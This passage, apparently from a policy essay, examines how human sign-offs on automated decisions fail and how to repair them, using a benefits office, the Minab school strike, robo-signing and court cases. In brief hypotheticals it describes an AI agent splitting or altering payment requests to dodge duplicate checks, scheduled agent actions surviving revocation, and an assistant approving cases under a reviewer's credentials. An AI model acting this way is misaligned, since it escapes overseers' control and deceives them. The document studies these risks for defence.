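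Another approach is to make mistakes easier to undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and requires approval in advance only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to reject. The benefits office could similarly write to a claimant and wait ten days before stopping her payment. She might then send the missing payslip, though some claimants would not open the letter or understand it.

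The benefits office would do better to keep paying anyone whose case it has no time to review. It would then suspend payments only after a reviewer had examined the case and decided to do so. The office would overpay some claimants, but it could try to recover the money. Before PXDX, Cigna similarly paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bill. California's health insurance law likewise requires a clinician only for denials.

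The office could also hire more reviewers. Spending six minutes on each of the 400 cases would take 40 hours a day, or seven reviewers instead of four. Muney objected to manual review at Cigna because it would have required many more medical directors and raised administrative costs. That expense is real, but an organisation that says it has too much to review has usually chosen how many decisions to propose and how many reviewers to pay.

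## How do expiring approvals fail in practice?

An expiring approval protects people only if someone reviews the decision again when the approval runs out. Organisations that have not set aside time for this review tend to extend the approval, renew it without reading the case, or proceed without approval.

### When the queue uses up the validity period

The benefits office's four reviewers need all of their combined 1,440 minutes a day to check 400 cases, so if one of them is ill for a day, 100 cases carry over and nobody has time to clear them. After four such absences, the office is a full day behind. If its approvals last one day from the date of the data, they then expire before anyone signs.

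Lapsed approvals then lengthen the queue, because each case comes back for another review. If a share *p* of approvals lapse before use, the office needs 400/(1 − *p*) reviews to settle 400 cases. If a quarter lapse, the office needs 533 reviews a day, which leaves 2.7 minutes for each.

An office with a little slack can still have long delays. In a textbook model of a single reviewer, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before she opens a case depends on *u*, the share of her time that she is busy:

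```
average wait = time per case × u / (1 − u)
```

If a reviewer spends 3.6 minutes on each case, a new case waits about 14 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, 68 minutes at 95%, and nearly six hours at 99%.

Staff who keep seeing approvals lapse will ask for longer ones. The US Department of Defense gave in to this pressure in January 2017, when it responded to a backlog of background investigations by extending the interval between checks on people with top-secret clearance from five years to six. Nothing suggested that the old checks had become reliable for longer. The US government has since moved towards continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert staff to events such as an arrest, so that less depends on the date of the last full investigation.

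A simpler remedy for the benefits office is to review cases closer to the suspension date. If reviewers open Friday's suspensions on Thursday instead of Monday, fewer approvals expire and the evidence is fresher. But if a reviewer were absent on Thursday, some cases would go unreviewed, and the office would have to keep paying those claimants for another period.

### What happens when nobody answers

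Every sign-off system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The same rule can protect one person and harm another, depending on whether the decision takes something away or grants it.

| Rule for an unanswered request | Proposed suspension | Application for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | Payments continue | Applicant gets nothing and must apply again |
| Hold it | Payments continue while the evidence ages | Applicant gets nothing while she waits |
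| Pass it to another approver | Payments continue until that person decides | Applicant waits, but someone is responsible for deciding |
| Treat silence as consent | Payments stop without a review | Payments start without a review |

Blocking works well for the suspension but poorly for the application, because a claimant with no income can't tell a blocked request from a refusal. The office should instead pass her case to another approver and, if that person doesn't answer either, start provisional payments that it can adjust later.

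Deployment tools, which put new versions of software into use, usually block a new version if nobody approves it in time. According to GitHub's documentation, a deployment that needs a reviewer's approval fails if nobody gives it within 30 days. Amazon's CodePipeline allows seven days by default. Such long waits are tolerable when the old version keeps running. If the benefits office used GitHub's setting for new applications, people whose applications nobody approved would go without money for a month and then be turned down.

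These timeouts limit only how long a request can wait, so the company needs a separate limit on how old the supporting test results can be.

Some laws treat an authority's silence as consent, which is called tacit approval. The EU's 2006 Services Directive generally deems a business's application for authorisation granted if the authority misses its deadline. Countries may make other arrangements where an overriding public interest justifies them, including the legitimate interests of third parties. France went further in 2014 and made two months of silence count as acceptance of many kinds of request.

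The case for tacit approval is that the authority caused the delay and so should bear the consequences. A builder who has waited two months for a permit did nothing wrong. If the benefits office applied tacit approval to suspensions, the claimant would bear the consequences instead. On a day with one reviewer missing, 100 suspensions would go ahead unread, and about five of them would be wrong.

By the same reasoning, silence should favour someone applying for a benefit. But France generally excludes requests for money from its rule, with some exceptions in social security. Governments understandably fear paying out large sums because an office was short of staff. A provisional payment is a better way to limit that risk than treating silence as a refusal.

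### Renewals that fall due together

Approvals that start on the same day also expire on the same day. Suppose a manager at the benefits office has to renew 240 staff permissions each year, such as a caseworker's right to open medical records, and each takes 20 minutes to check properly. If the expiry dates are spread over 240 working days, she has one to check each day. If all 240 expire on 31 December and she leaves them until the last working day, she has six hours for all of them, or 90 seconds each.

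Many organisations run exercises like this, called access reviews, to find employees who have kept permissions from a previous role. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people who conduct these reviews. The interviewees described difficulties with the number of permissions, their technical complexity and the frequency of the reviews. Reviewers needed to know each employee's job and why someone had granted the access, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

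The researchers then designed a screen that supplied more of this context and tested it against two commercial systems with more than 300 participants. Participants worked faster with the new screen on five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate on only one and less accurate on another. The time saved is useful when 240 permissions are due, but the results are weak evidence that a better screen will stop reviewers from renewing the wrong ones.

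The simplest remedy is to stagger the expiry dates. The office can also review a caseworker's permissions when she changes jobs, since that is when they are most likely to be out of date. This leaves fewer permissions for the annual review.

Reviewing several approvals together is reasonable if they depend on the same facts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest grouping an agent's related operations into one clearly scoped request, to spare users repeated prompts. A reviewer can make one decision for thirty caseworkers who do the same job and need the same database, but has to consider each person separately if their jobs differ, even when all thirty are on the same list.

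Staggered expiry dates don't help when one event invalidates many approvals at once. If reviewers sign suspensions four days ahead, a policy change invalidates nearly 1,600 approvals, and replacing them takes all the reviewers four days. The office should schedule such changes for a quiet week when it can, and otherwise keep paying until reviewers catch up.

### Renewing without new evidence

A renewal can look like a review even if nobody has learned anything new since the last approval. In the *Sgro* case, an official did this openly by changing the date on an expired search warrant. A modern approval screen makes it easier by showing the previous approval next to a button marked "extend". The manager assumes that the previous signer checked the facts, and next year her successor will assume that she did.

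The office could require every renewal to include at least one relevant fact dated after the previous approval, even if that fact supports the same conclusion as before. For example, "Checked 50 death-register records on 3 March, no errors" would count as new evidence, while "No change" would be acceptable only if someone had checked for changes.

"Remember my choice" settings remove the need to renew an approval. A user who approves one action and ticks a box gives a standing approval, often with no expiry date. Many Claude Code users use rules of this kind to avoid approval prompts.

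The saved choice may also come to cover something the user never considered. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a software tool begins forwarding data to an outside company but keeps the same name and accepts the same instructions, so a rule that allows the tool by name still allows it. They propose that tool makers publish a description of everything a tool can read, send or change. The system could then request approval again when the description changes, though this works only if the description is complete.

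Zhou and Zhang favour reusing approvals to reduce prompts, provided that the conditions behind the approval still hold. The box should therefore state those conditions, for example "allow this program to read files in this folder until Friday". Another remedy is to withdraw approvals that go unused. Since version 11, Google's Android system has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. Users have to decide again only if they return to the app.

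### Emergency routes that become routine

Organisations need a way to act without approval when waiting for it would do more harm. Hospitals, for example, often let doctors open patient records outside their own normal permissions if they give a reason, which is known as "breaking the glass". The danger is that staff will also use this route on ordinary days because it is the quickest.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital records system. Staff used the exception to normal access rules so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers thought it should no longer be called an exception. Checking for misuse afterwards was not feasible because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or useless to an auditor.

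This was one system, and most of the staff probably had good reasons for making exceptions. If doctors regularly need records that the normal rules deny them, the rules are wrong. Røstad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons staff gave to work out which kinds of access the hospital should have allowed under its normal rules. Allowing those would leave few enough exceptions for someone to read.

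An emergency route at the benefits office might let staff suspend payments to a suspected fraud ring immediately, with a full review within two days. Two such cases a week would be easy to check. If staff sent 100 cases a day this way, reviewing them afterwards would take as long as reviewing them beforehand, and claimants would lose their payments before anyone checked. If staff use the route more than a set number of times, perhaps five a month, a senior manager should have to explain what is wrong with the normal process. The office should not automatically block the sixth use, since that emergency may be real.

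### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to a July CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

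The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying reporting by The Washington Post, dates the wall between the building and the base to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also reports that the US military had listed the building as a factory and an approved target. The approval therefore seems to have relied on a description about ten years out of date.

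Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop its targets. According to Common Dreams, the commanders received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". All these accounts come from the same CNN reporting, so they do not corroborate one another.

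Both of the military's target databases required staff to update the information before using it, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's report. If CNN's sources are right, this expiry rule only produced a warning, which a commander in a hurry could ignore, and did not block use of the outdated information.

Rushed analysts had updated the records for the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and many of the other records were still out of date when the war began. That order was sensible, but striking the remaining targets unchecked was much harder to justify. Buildings don't move, so commanders could probably have postponed strikes on the unverified fixed sites with less harm to the campaign than postponing strikes on launchers, though they would have lost some surprise.

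Analysts had also reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and an analyst's 2019 note never reached commanders, The Decoder reports. In July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but that its findings did not reach the database. Closer reading by the final approver might not have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones.

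Sources disagree about how much AI contributed. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes AI tools, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Teams worked in parallel and had prepared many targets beforehand, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An old database entry would mislead a commander with or without AI, but faster planning leaves less time for someone to notice the error.

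Staffing may also have mattered. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) describes a 90% cut to the teams that help check targets. It also describes a preliminary US assessment that found the United States at fault.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first draft in April and that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has held it since. An official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which required further investigation. Until the report is published, the explanation of the strike depends largely on unnamed sources.

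Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Even after a target has been approved, the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify it, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. This would probably have flagged the school, but it would not have helped if commanders could dismiss the flag as easily as the old warnings. A stronger rule would block every target with expired information until a named officer checked it against current images or accepted responsibility in writing for striking it unchecked.

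### When an approval ends halfway through a task

The benefits office's procedure checks the approval and stops the payment in one step, but longer tasks can't work this way. Suppose a full suspension means telling the bank to stop Friday's payment, telling the local council to stop the claimant's housing support, and writing to the claimant about her right to appeal. Suppose also that the reviewer withdraws approval after the message to the bank has gone out.

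Withdrawing the approval stops the office from starting the next step but does not recall a message already sent. Zhou and Zhang explain that once a system has submitted a request to an outside service, only that service can prevent the effect. If the bank has received the message, the office has to ask it to reinstate the payment. If the council has already read the claimant's file, withdrawing the approval cannot undo the disclosure.

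*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a controller can wrongly treat a task as stopped. Even after the controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credentials and detects that the local program has closed, a message already waiting in another company's queue can still trigger the action.

Zhu and Wang demonstrated this in a small set of test runs without real outside services. An action that the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in a third that only withdrew its authority at the source. Two runs that also blocked the action at the point where it takes effect stopped it, as did one run after a restart and one with an outdated process. The tests show that the block can work, but they don't measure how often real services would need it. Many outside services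 don't offer such a block, and for those Zhu and Wang's method reports the outcome as undetermined instead of assuming that the task has stopped.

When a connection fails, it is often unclear whether an approved action took effect. If the office asks the bank to stop a £410 payment and gets no reply before the approval expires, the payment may or may not have stopped. The expired approval rightly prevents a second attempt, but someone still has to ask the bank what happened. If the office assumes the first attempt failed when it actually worked, its records will show the claimant as paid even though she never received the money.

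An office can exceed an approval's use limit when it doesn't know whether some actions went through. If a manager has approved 200 suspensions, and the office has completed 198 and doesn't know the outcome of two more, Zhou and Zhang's approach would count all 200 as used. Otherwise the office could carry out two more and reach 202 if the uncertain ones had succeeded. Giving each payment request a permanent identifier helps the bank recognise a repeat, but an AI agent may respond to a failure by changing the amount or splitting the request, which makes the repeat look new.

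Stopping everything when the approval expires can also leave the claimant worse off than finishing would. In the example, her payment has stopped but the letter explaining how to appeal has not gone out. Before the first step, the office should check that the approval will last long enough for the whole task, and it should check again before each later step that could harm her. If the approval expires partway through, the office should reverse what it can and still send the letter, with an accurate account of which payments have stopped.

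## What goes wrong when approval is delegated?

A delegated approval comes from a person or system acting in place of the person the rule names. Most organisations need such approvals, because the named person may be ill or responsible for more decisions than anyone could review. But a deputy may lack the authority or knowledge to decide, and two people may each assume the other has checked.

### When officials may decide for a minister

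British laws give "the Secretary of State" so many powers that no minister could exercise them all personally. Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, officials normally exercise these powers under the minister's authority. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that the law treats the official as the minister's "alter ego", so this is not delegation in the usual sense. Someone who delegates a power to an outsider must keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably their own, but a minister need not supervise officials that closely.

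A reviewer at the benefits office could therefore sign a suspension on a minister's behalf, but software can't simply take her place. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, treats Carltona as an exception to the rule that public bodies must not delegate their discretion. If a computer appears to have made the decision, a court might regard that as unlawful delegation, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law*. Parliament can expressly allow computers to make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 does so for certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation, although data-protection law may still require safeguards.

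A case about detention without trial clarified the limits of Carltona. In July 1973, a junior minister made an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice, and courts convicted him both times. Three decades later, the government released a 1974 legal opinion suggesting that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally. The UK Supreme Court agreed in *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2020) and quashed the convictions.

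The judges relied mainly on the wording of the law, under which making an order and signing it were separate acts. A junior minister could sign, but only the Secretary of State could make the order. The judges also considered the seriousness of detaining someone without trial, potentially for ever, and found no evidence that deciding personally would have been an impossible burden for the Secretary of State. The order was therefore invalid despite the valid signature, because the Secretary of State had never considered it.

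Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, also doubted that courts should presume that Carltona applies. That remark did not decide the case, but Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that officials who assume they may act unless a statute clearly says otherwise might have to reconsider that assumption.

In 2023, Parliament unanimously adopted two provisions to reverse the ruling, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* (2025). The Northern Ireland High Court found them incompatible with human rights in February 2024, and a new government dropped the appeal that July. The government's replacement bill would retroactively treat junior ministers' orders as the Secretary of State's and prevent Adams and others from claiming compensation. The House of Commons passed it in October 2026. The House of Lords debated its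 main principles on 2 December, according to 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026), so it is not yet law.

In the UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the government argues that the Secretary of State would have made the same decision on the same material. That may be true, but the same argument would excuse almost any missing approval, since an organisation can always say that the right person would have agreed. It also leaves out one reason for naming a senior person, which is to make that person answer for the decision.

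### A tax letter that nobody read

An Australian case raised the question of whether an official who never read the letter announcing a decision had made one. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter saying the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. The letter went out before the officer had read it. Relying on it, Pintarich borrowed money and paid that sum in full, but the tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

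In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed that a letter from the tax office appeared to settle the taxpayer's whole debt, but they still ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion as well as express it, and nobody had reached one about the interest on the debt.

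Justice Kerr disagreed. He argued that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with automation, and that officials should not be able to disown an apparent decision by citing what they had been thinking. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, signs and sends without noticing a typing error. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted it. Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

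Kerr's objection is persuasive, because the recipient can't know whether an official read the letter. If the benefits office's software sent a claimant a letter cancelling a debt, the office could use the majority's reasoning to collect the money anyway. That reasoning might also help a claimant challenge a suspension that nobody considered. But it probably wouldn't invalidate most rubber-stamp approvals, because a reviewer who presses "approve" after glancing at a case for a second still means to approve the suspension, whereas the Australian officer hadn't meant to decide about the interest.

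### What a signer has to find out

A British official who does make the decision must also know enough to make it. This duty comes from a 1976 dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. But he had not established whether the council could select pupils without them, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

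Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should extend to AI. If a system materially influences a decision, the authority should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. This is a proposal for how courts should apply the duty. The existing test is lenient, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens important rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more heavily officials rely on a system, the more central its reliability becomes to a rational decision.

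The benefits office should therefore find out how often the software is wrong and whether the supplier tested it on people with irregular wages, and keep the answers current, because no reviewer can do this in 3.6 minutes. The reviewer needs specific answers, such as "It often misreads two months' wages paid together", which would give her a reason to open the payslips. Being told that the software is 95% accurate might only make her doubt herself, as the advertised accuracy may have done to the physicians in the heart-sound experiment.

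### Robo-signing

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to repossess a home. To win without a trial, it files a statement of what the borrower owes, sworn to by someone with personal knowledge of the records. By 2010, large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, were mass-producing these statements.

Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the servicer GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month. In a 160-hour month, that would leave him less than a minute for each. He compared the amounts owed with a computer record, but he did not read the statements in full or check the attached documents. He also did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents indicated that he had. An employee of JPMorgan Chase testified that her team signed about 18,000 documents a month. The practice became known as robo-signing.

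GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, other large banks soon suspended foreclosures, and state attorneys general began a joint investigation. In February 2012, five servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. About $1.5 billion went in cash to people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011, a little under $1,500 each.

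The banks said that the facts were generally right and that the borrowers had fallen behind. This was probably true of many borrowers, which is partly why the practice lasted, since a false statement about a real debt rarely caused a dispute. But courts accepted these statements in place of a trial because someone had supposedly checked the records, so a borrower whose payments the servicer had misrecorded could lose her home without anyone checking them.

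The settlement required signers to have personal knowledge based on a review of the records. It also required enough trained staff and banned pay incentives that encouraged haste. The staffing and pay conditions matter most, because Stephan's statements had already claimed personal knowledge, and he would have signed stricter wording without reading it too.

### Why two signatures may be no better than one

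An organisation worried about careless approvals may add a second approver, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. If two reviewers at the benefits office each miss 40% of errors, independently of each other, both will miss only 16%. About three of the 20 wrong suspensions would then get through each day instead of eight.

That calculation fails if the reviewers rely on each other. The later reviewer may see her colleague's signature and assume that the case is sound. The earlier one may take less care because someone else will check the case afterwards. If this lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 40%, about seven errors will get through, only slightly fewer than with one careful review. If the later reviewer copies her colleague's decision, the second review will catch no additional errors.

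Hospitals have long relied on double checks, especially for medicines given to children. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A researcher who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

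Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| "Primed" (one nurse shared information that could influence the other) | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always double-checked when the policy required it, so an auditor counting signatures would have been satisfied. But Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these required checks and fewer errors. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

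The study could have missed a moderate benefit from double-checking because it had only 231 incomplete or missing checks for comparison, and its 36 independent checks are too few to judge independent checking. When nurses chose to double-check a dose without having to, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. They may have taken more care over checks they chose to make, but the study only observed what nurses did, so these doses may have differed in other ways.

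The benefits office could make its checks more independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer and notes from the second. It could also have the two reviewers check different things, with one reading the claimant's documents and the other calling her employer.

The other difficulty is that reviewing every case twice would halve the time for each review. Even if the reviews were fully independent, each reviewer would have to catch at least 37% of errors in 1.8 minutes for the pair to match one reviewer who catches 60% in 3.6 minutes.

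### Deputies and long chains

When an approver is away, the organisation may appoint a deputy who knows less. An approver may also rely on someone with less expertise to examine the case. British physician associates, who have less medical training than doctors, cannot prescribe, so a doctor has to sign the prescription for any drug they recommend. The doctor may know the patient only through the associate's account, which may leave out signs the associate didn't know to look for.

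Job titles can hide differences in people's ability to spot a mistake. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Physician and Anaesthesia Associates* (2025), the British Medical Association challenged in court the regulator's decisions to apply the same basic professional standards to doctors and associates and to call them all "medical professionals". The court dismissed the claim in April 2025. Shared standards of conduct are reasonable, but they don't make people equally able to spot errors. At the benefits office, a temporary reviewer could safely approve suspensions where the death register matches the claimant's full details, and leave cases involving disputed wages to an experienced colleague.

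In longer chains, each person may know only part of the case. Suppose the tax authority supplies wage records, a contractor matches them to claimants, a supplier's software proposes which payments to suspend, and a reviewer signs off on the suspensions. The contractor passes along doubtful name matches, expecting the reviewer to check them. The reviewer sees only "matched" and assumes the contractor has already checked. Both followed their instructions, but a claimant loses her payment because she was matched to someone else's wages.

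Software agents can quickly build chains of delegation by passing parts of a task to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a working document for internet engineers, Reece (2026) points out that no organisation then sees the whole chain. Reece proposes that each link should be able to narrow the authority it received but never widen it. A requirement for human approval should stay attached to the task so that no agent can drop it, and a system that doesn't recognise the requirement should refuse to act.

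These rules would stop the fourth agent in a chain from making a payment that the first had no authority to make. But the reviewer still wouldn't know that the contractor had doubts about a name unless each organisation passed on its uncertainties along with its results, with a note such as "matched on surname and birth year only".

A chain of delegation can also end with an AI system without anyone intending it. *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (English, 2026) describes a routine application to an English court, for which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, asked an AI system what the insolvency rules said instead of looking them up. The system invented a rule that would have given the court the power the firm wanted. Nobody checked the answers, despite the system's warning that they needed checking, and the invented text reached the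 judge in the firm's letter.

After the judge questioned the wording, the firm sent another letter calling it a "summary conclusion". The judge concluded this was probably a serious lack of care, not deliberate dishonesty. The firm agreed to pay extra costs, and the case went to the solicitors' regulator. A partner who read the letter for sense and style would probably have missed the mistake, but looking up the rule would have exposed it at once.

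### AI as reviewer or deputy

An AI system that helps a reviewer by finding evidence, summarising the file or recommending an answer carries different risks from one that approves the decision in her place.

One reason to use AI is that human reviewers have limits. Sales points out that no official with a large caseload could compare each decision with all past ones for consistency, whereas an automated system can. It can also keep a detailed record. A program that found the payslips would leave the reviewer more time to read them. Where people barely check, as with the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer can catch far more.

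Summaries are riskier, because a reviewer can't notice what a summary leaves out. In 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published an evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool saved staff about 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those from the trial. At that rate, 36 of the benefits office's 400 daily summaries would be faulty. The office could find them only by comparing the summaries with the files, which would use up much of the time saved.

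Public bodies face a similar problem when they ask thousands of people for their views. According to Pinsent Masons, officials need not read every response themselves, but if they rely on an AI summary, they must take care that it is fair and gives enough prominence to the most important points. For a single claimant, the most important point may be one sentence that the summary omits. A safer tool would link every statement to the page it came from and list the documents it couldn't read. It could also be set to look for reasons not to suspend the payment, since the original software has already produced the case for suspending it.

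A separate AI reviewer adds protection only if it makes different mistakes from the first system. The same concern underlies Colorado's bar on AI assistance in later reviews. If the human reviewers miss eight wrong suspensions a day, the AI reviewer might catch half of them, or none if it misreads the wage records the same way the first system did.

The office could get much of the benefit by letting the AI reviewer stop a suspension but never approve one. If it wrongly objected to 5% of the 380 correct suspensions, staff would have 19 extra cases to look at each day. Those mistakes would take up staff time and perhaps lead to some overpayments, whereas a wrongly approved suspension could leave a claimant unable to pay her rent.

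When an AI assistant replaces a reviewer outright, the records may not show it. Suppose a reviewer lets an assistant operate her account, and it works through the queue while she is at lunch. Every approval carries her valid signature. Reece notes that when an agent acts with a person's credentials, no record can prove that someone other than the agent gave the approval. The office should give the assistant its own account, without the power to approve, and require the reviewer to confirm each approval on a device the assistant cannot control.

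### The moral crumple zone

Delegation can also shift blame to someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the human bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

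One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

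The idea is harder to apply when the person really was careless. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency. The company had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some responsibility, but so did the people who expected her to watch a machine for hours without losing concentration.

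Penalties sometimes fall on the organisation, or on the person who controlled the work, rather than on the employees who signed. In the robo-signing affair, the servicers paid the settlement, and few of the employees who signed faced prosecution. Prosecutors did pursue Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX and organised the work in which its staff forged signatures. A court sentenced her to five years in prison.

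A fair division of responsibility would follow each person's power to prevent the mistake. For a wrong suspension at the benefits office, that might look like this:

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer had the payslips and enough time but didn't open them | The reviewer |
| The payslips took six minutes to read and she had 3.6 | The manager who set the workload |
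| The screen did not show that payslips had arrived | The supplier, and whoever accepted the design |
| An untrained deputy approved the case | The manager who appointed the deputy |
| An update made the software misread wages | The supplier, and the manager who put it into use without testing it |

Several of these may be true at once, so for each review the office would need to record the reviewer's name, how many cases she had that day, what was on her screen and which version of the software made the proposal. The office would also have to let her refuse to sign when she hasn't had time to read a file, without counting the refusal against her. Otherwise, her signature would be little evidence that she had reviewed the case.

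When approval is delegated, everyone involved could blame someone else for a mistake. A reviewer could cite her workload, her manager the budget and the supplier its contract. Huq notes that legal responsibility stays with the public authority when AI assists its officials. If a claimant's payment is wrongly stopped, the authority should therefore restore it and compensate her before working out who was at fault. A senior manager with the power to hire reviewers or switch off the software should answer for the whole process.

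## How can an organisation test and repair its sign-offs?

An organisation can test its sign-offs by measuring how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop, and repair them by changing whatever makes reviewers miss the rest. The override rate is easier to collect, but it doesn't show whether the reviews were careful.

### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a second benefits office uses the same software and also gets 400 proposals a day, 20 of them wrong. Reviewers at each office reject 12 a day, an override rate of 3%. At the first office, all 12 rejected proposals are wrong suspensions, while reviewers at the second reject cases at random to look busy.

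| Average per day | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong suspensions stopped | 12 | 0.6 |
| Wrong suspensions let through | 8 | 19.4 |
| Correct suspensions rejected | 0 | 11.4 |

The figure of 0.6 is 12 × 20/400. On just over half of days, the second office would catch no errors. It would make about 31 wrong decisions a day, compared with 20 if its reviewers approved everything.

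An override quota would make this worse. A manager might reason that a perfect reviewer would reject 5% of cases, and so set a target of 20 rejections a day. Reviewers at the first office would find 12 errors and need eight more rejections to meet the target. If they picked those at random, they would catch one more wrong suspension about every six days but reject nearly eight correct ones every day. If the supplier then cut the software's error rate to 1%, reviewers would have to reject at least 16 correct suspensions a day to meet the target.

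Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) notes that guidance from European and British regulators has treated very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. But people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. In several US jurisdictions, judges have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

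A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it fell from 3% to 0.5% after a software update, the software might have improved or the reviewers might have stopped reading. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about a system with almost no overrides. To find out which happened, the office needs cases where it knows the correct answer.

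### Seeded test cases

An organisation can place a case with a known error, called a seeded test case, among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. The benefits office could take an old file in which an appeal proved the software wrong, change the identifying details and add it to a reviewer's queue.

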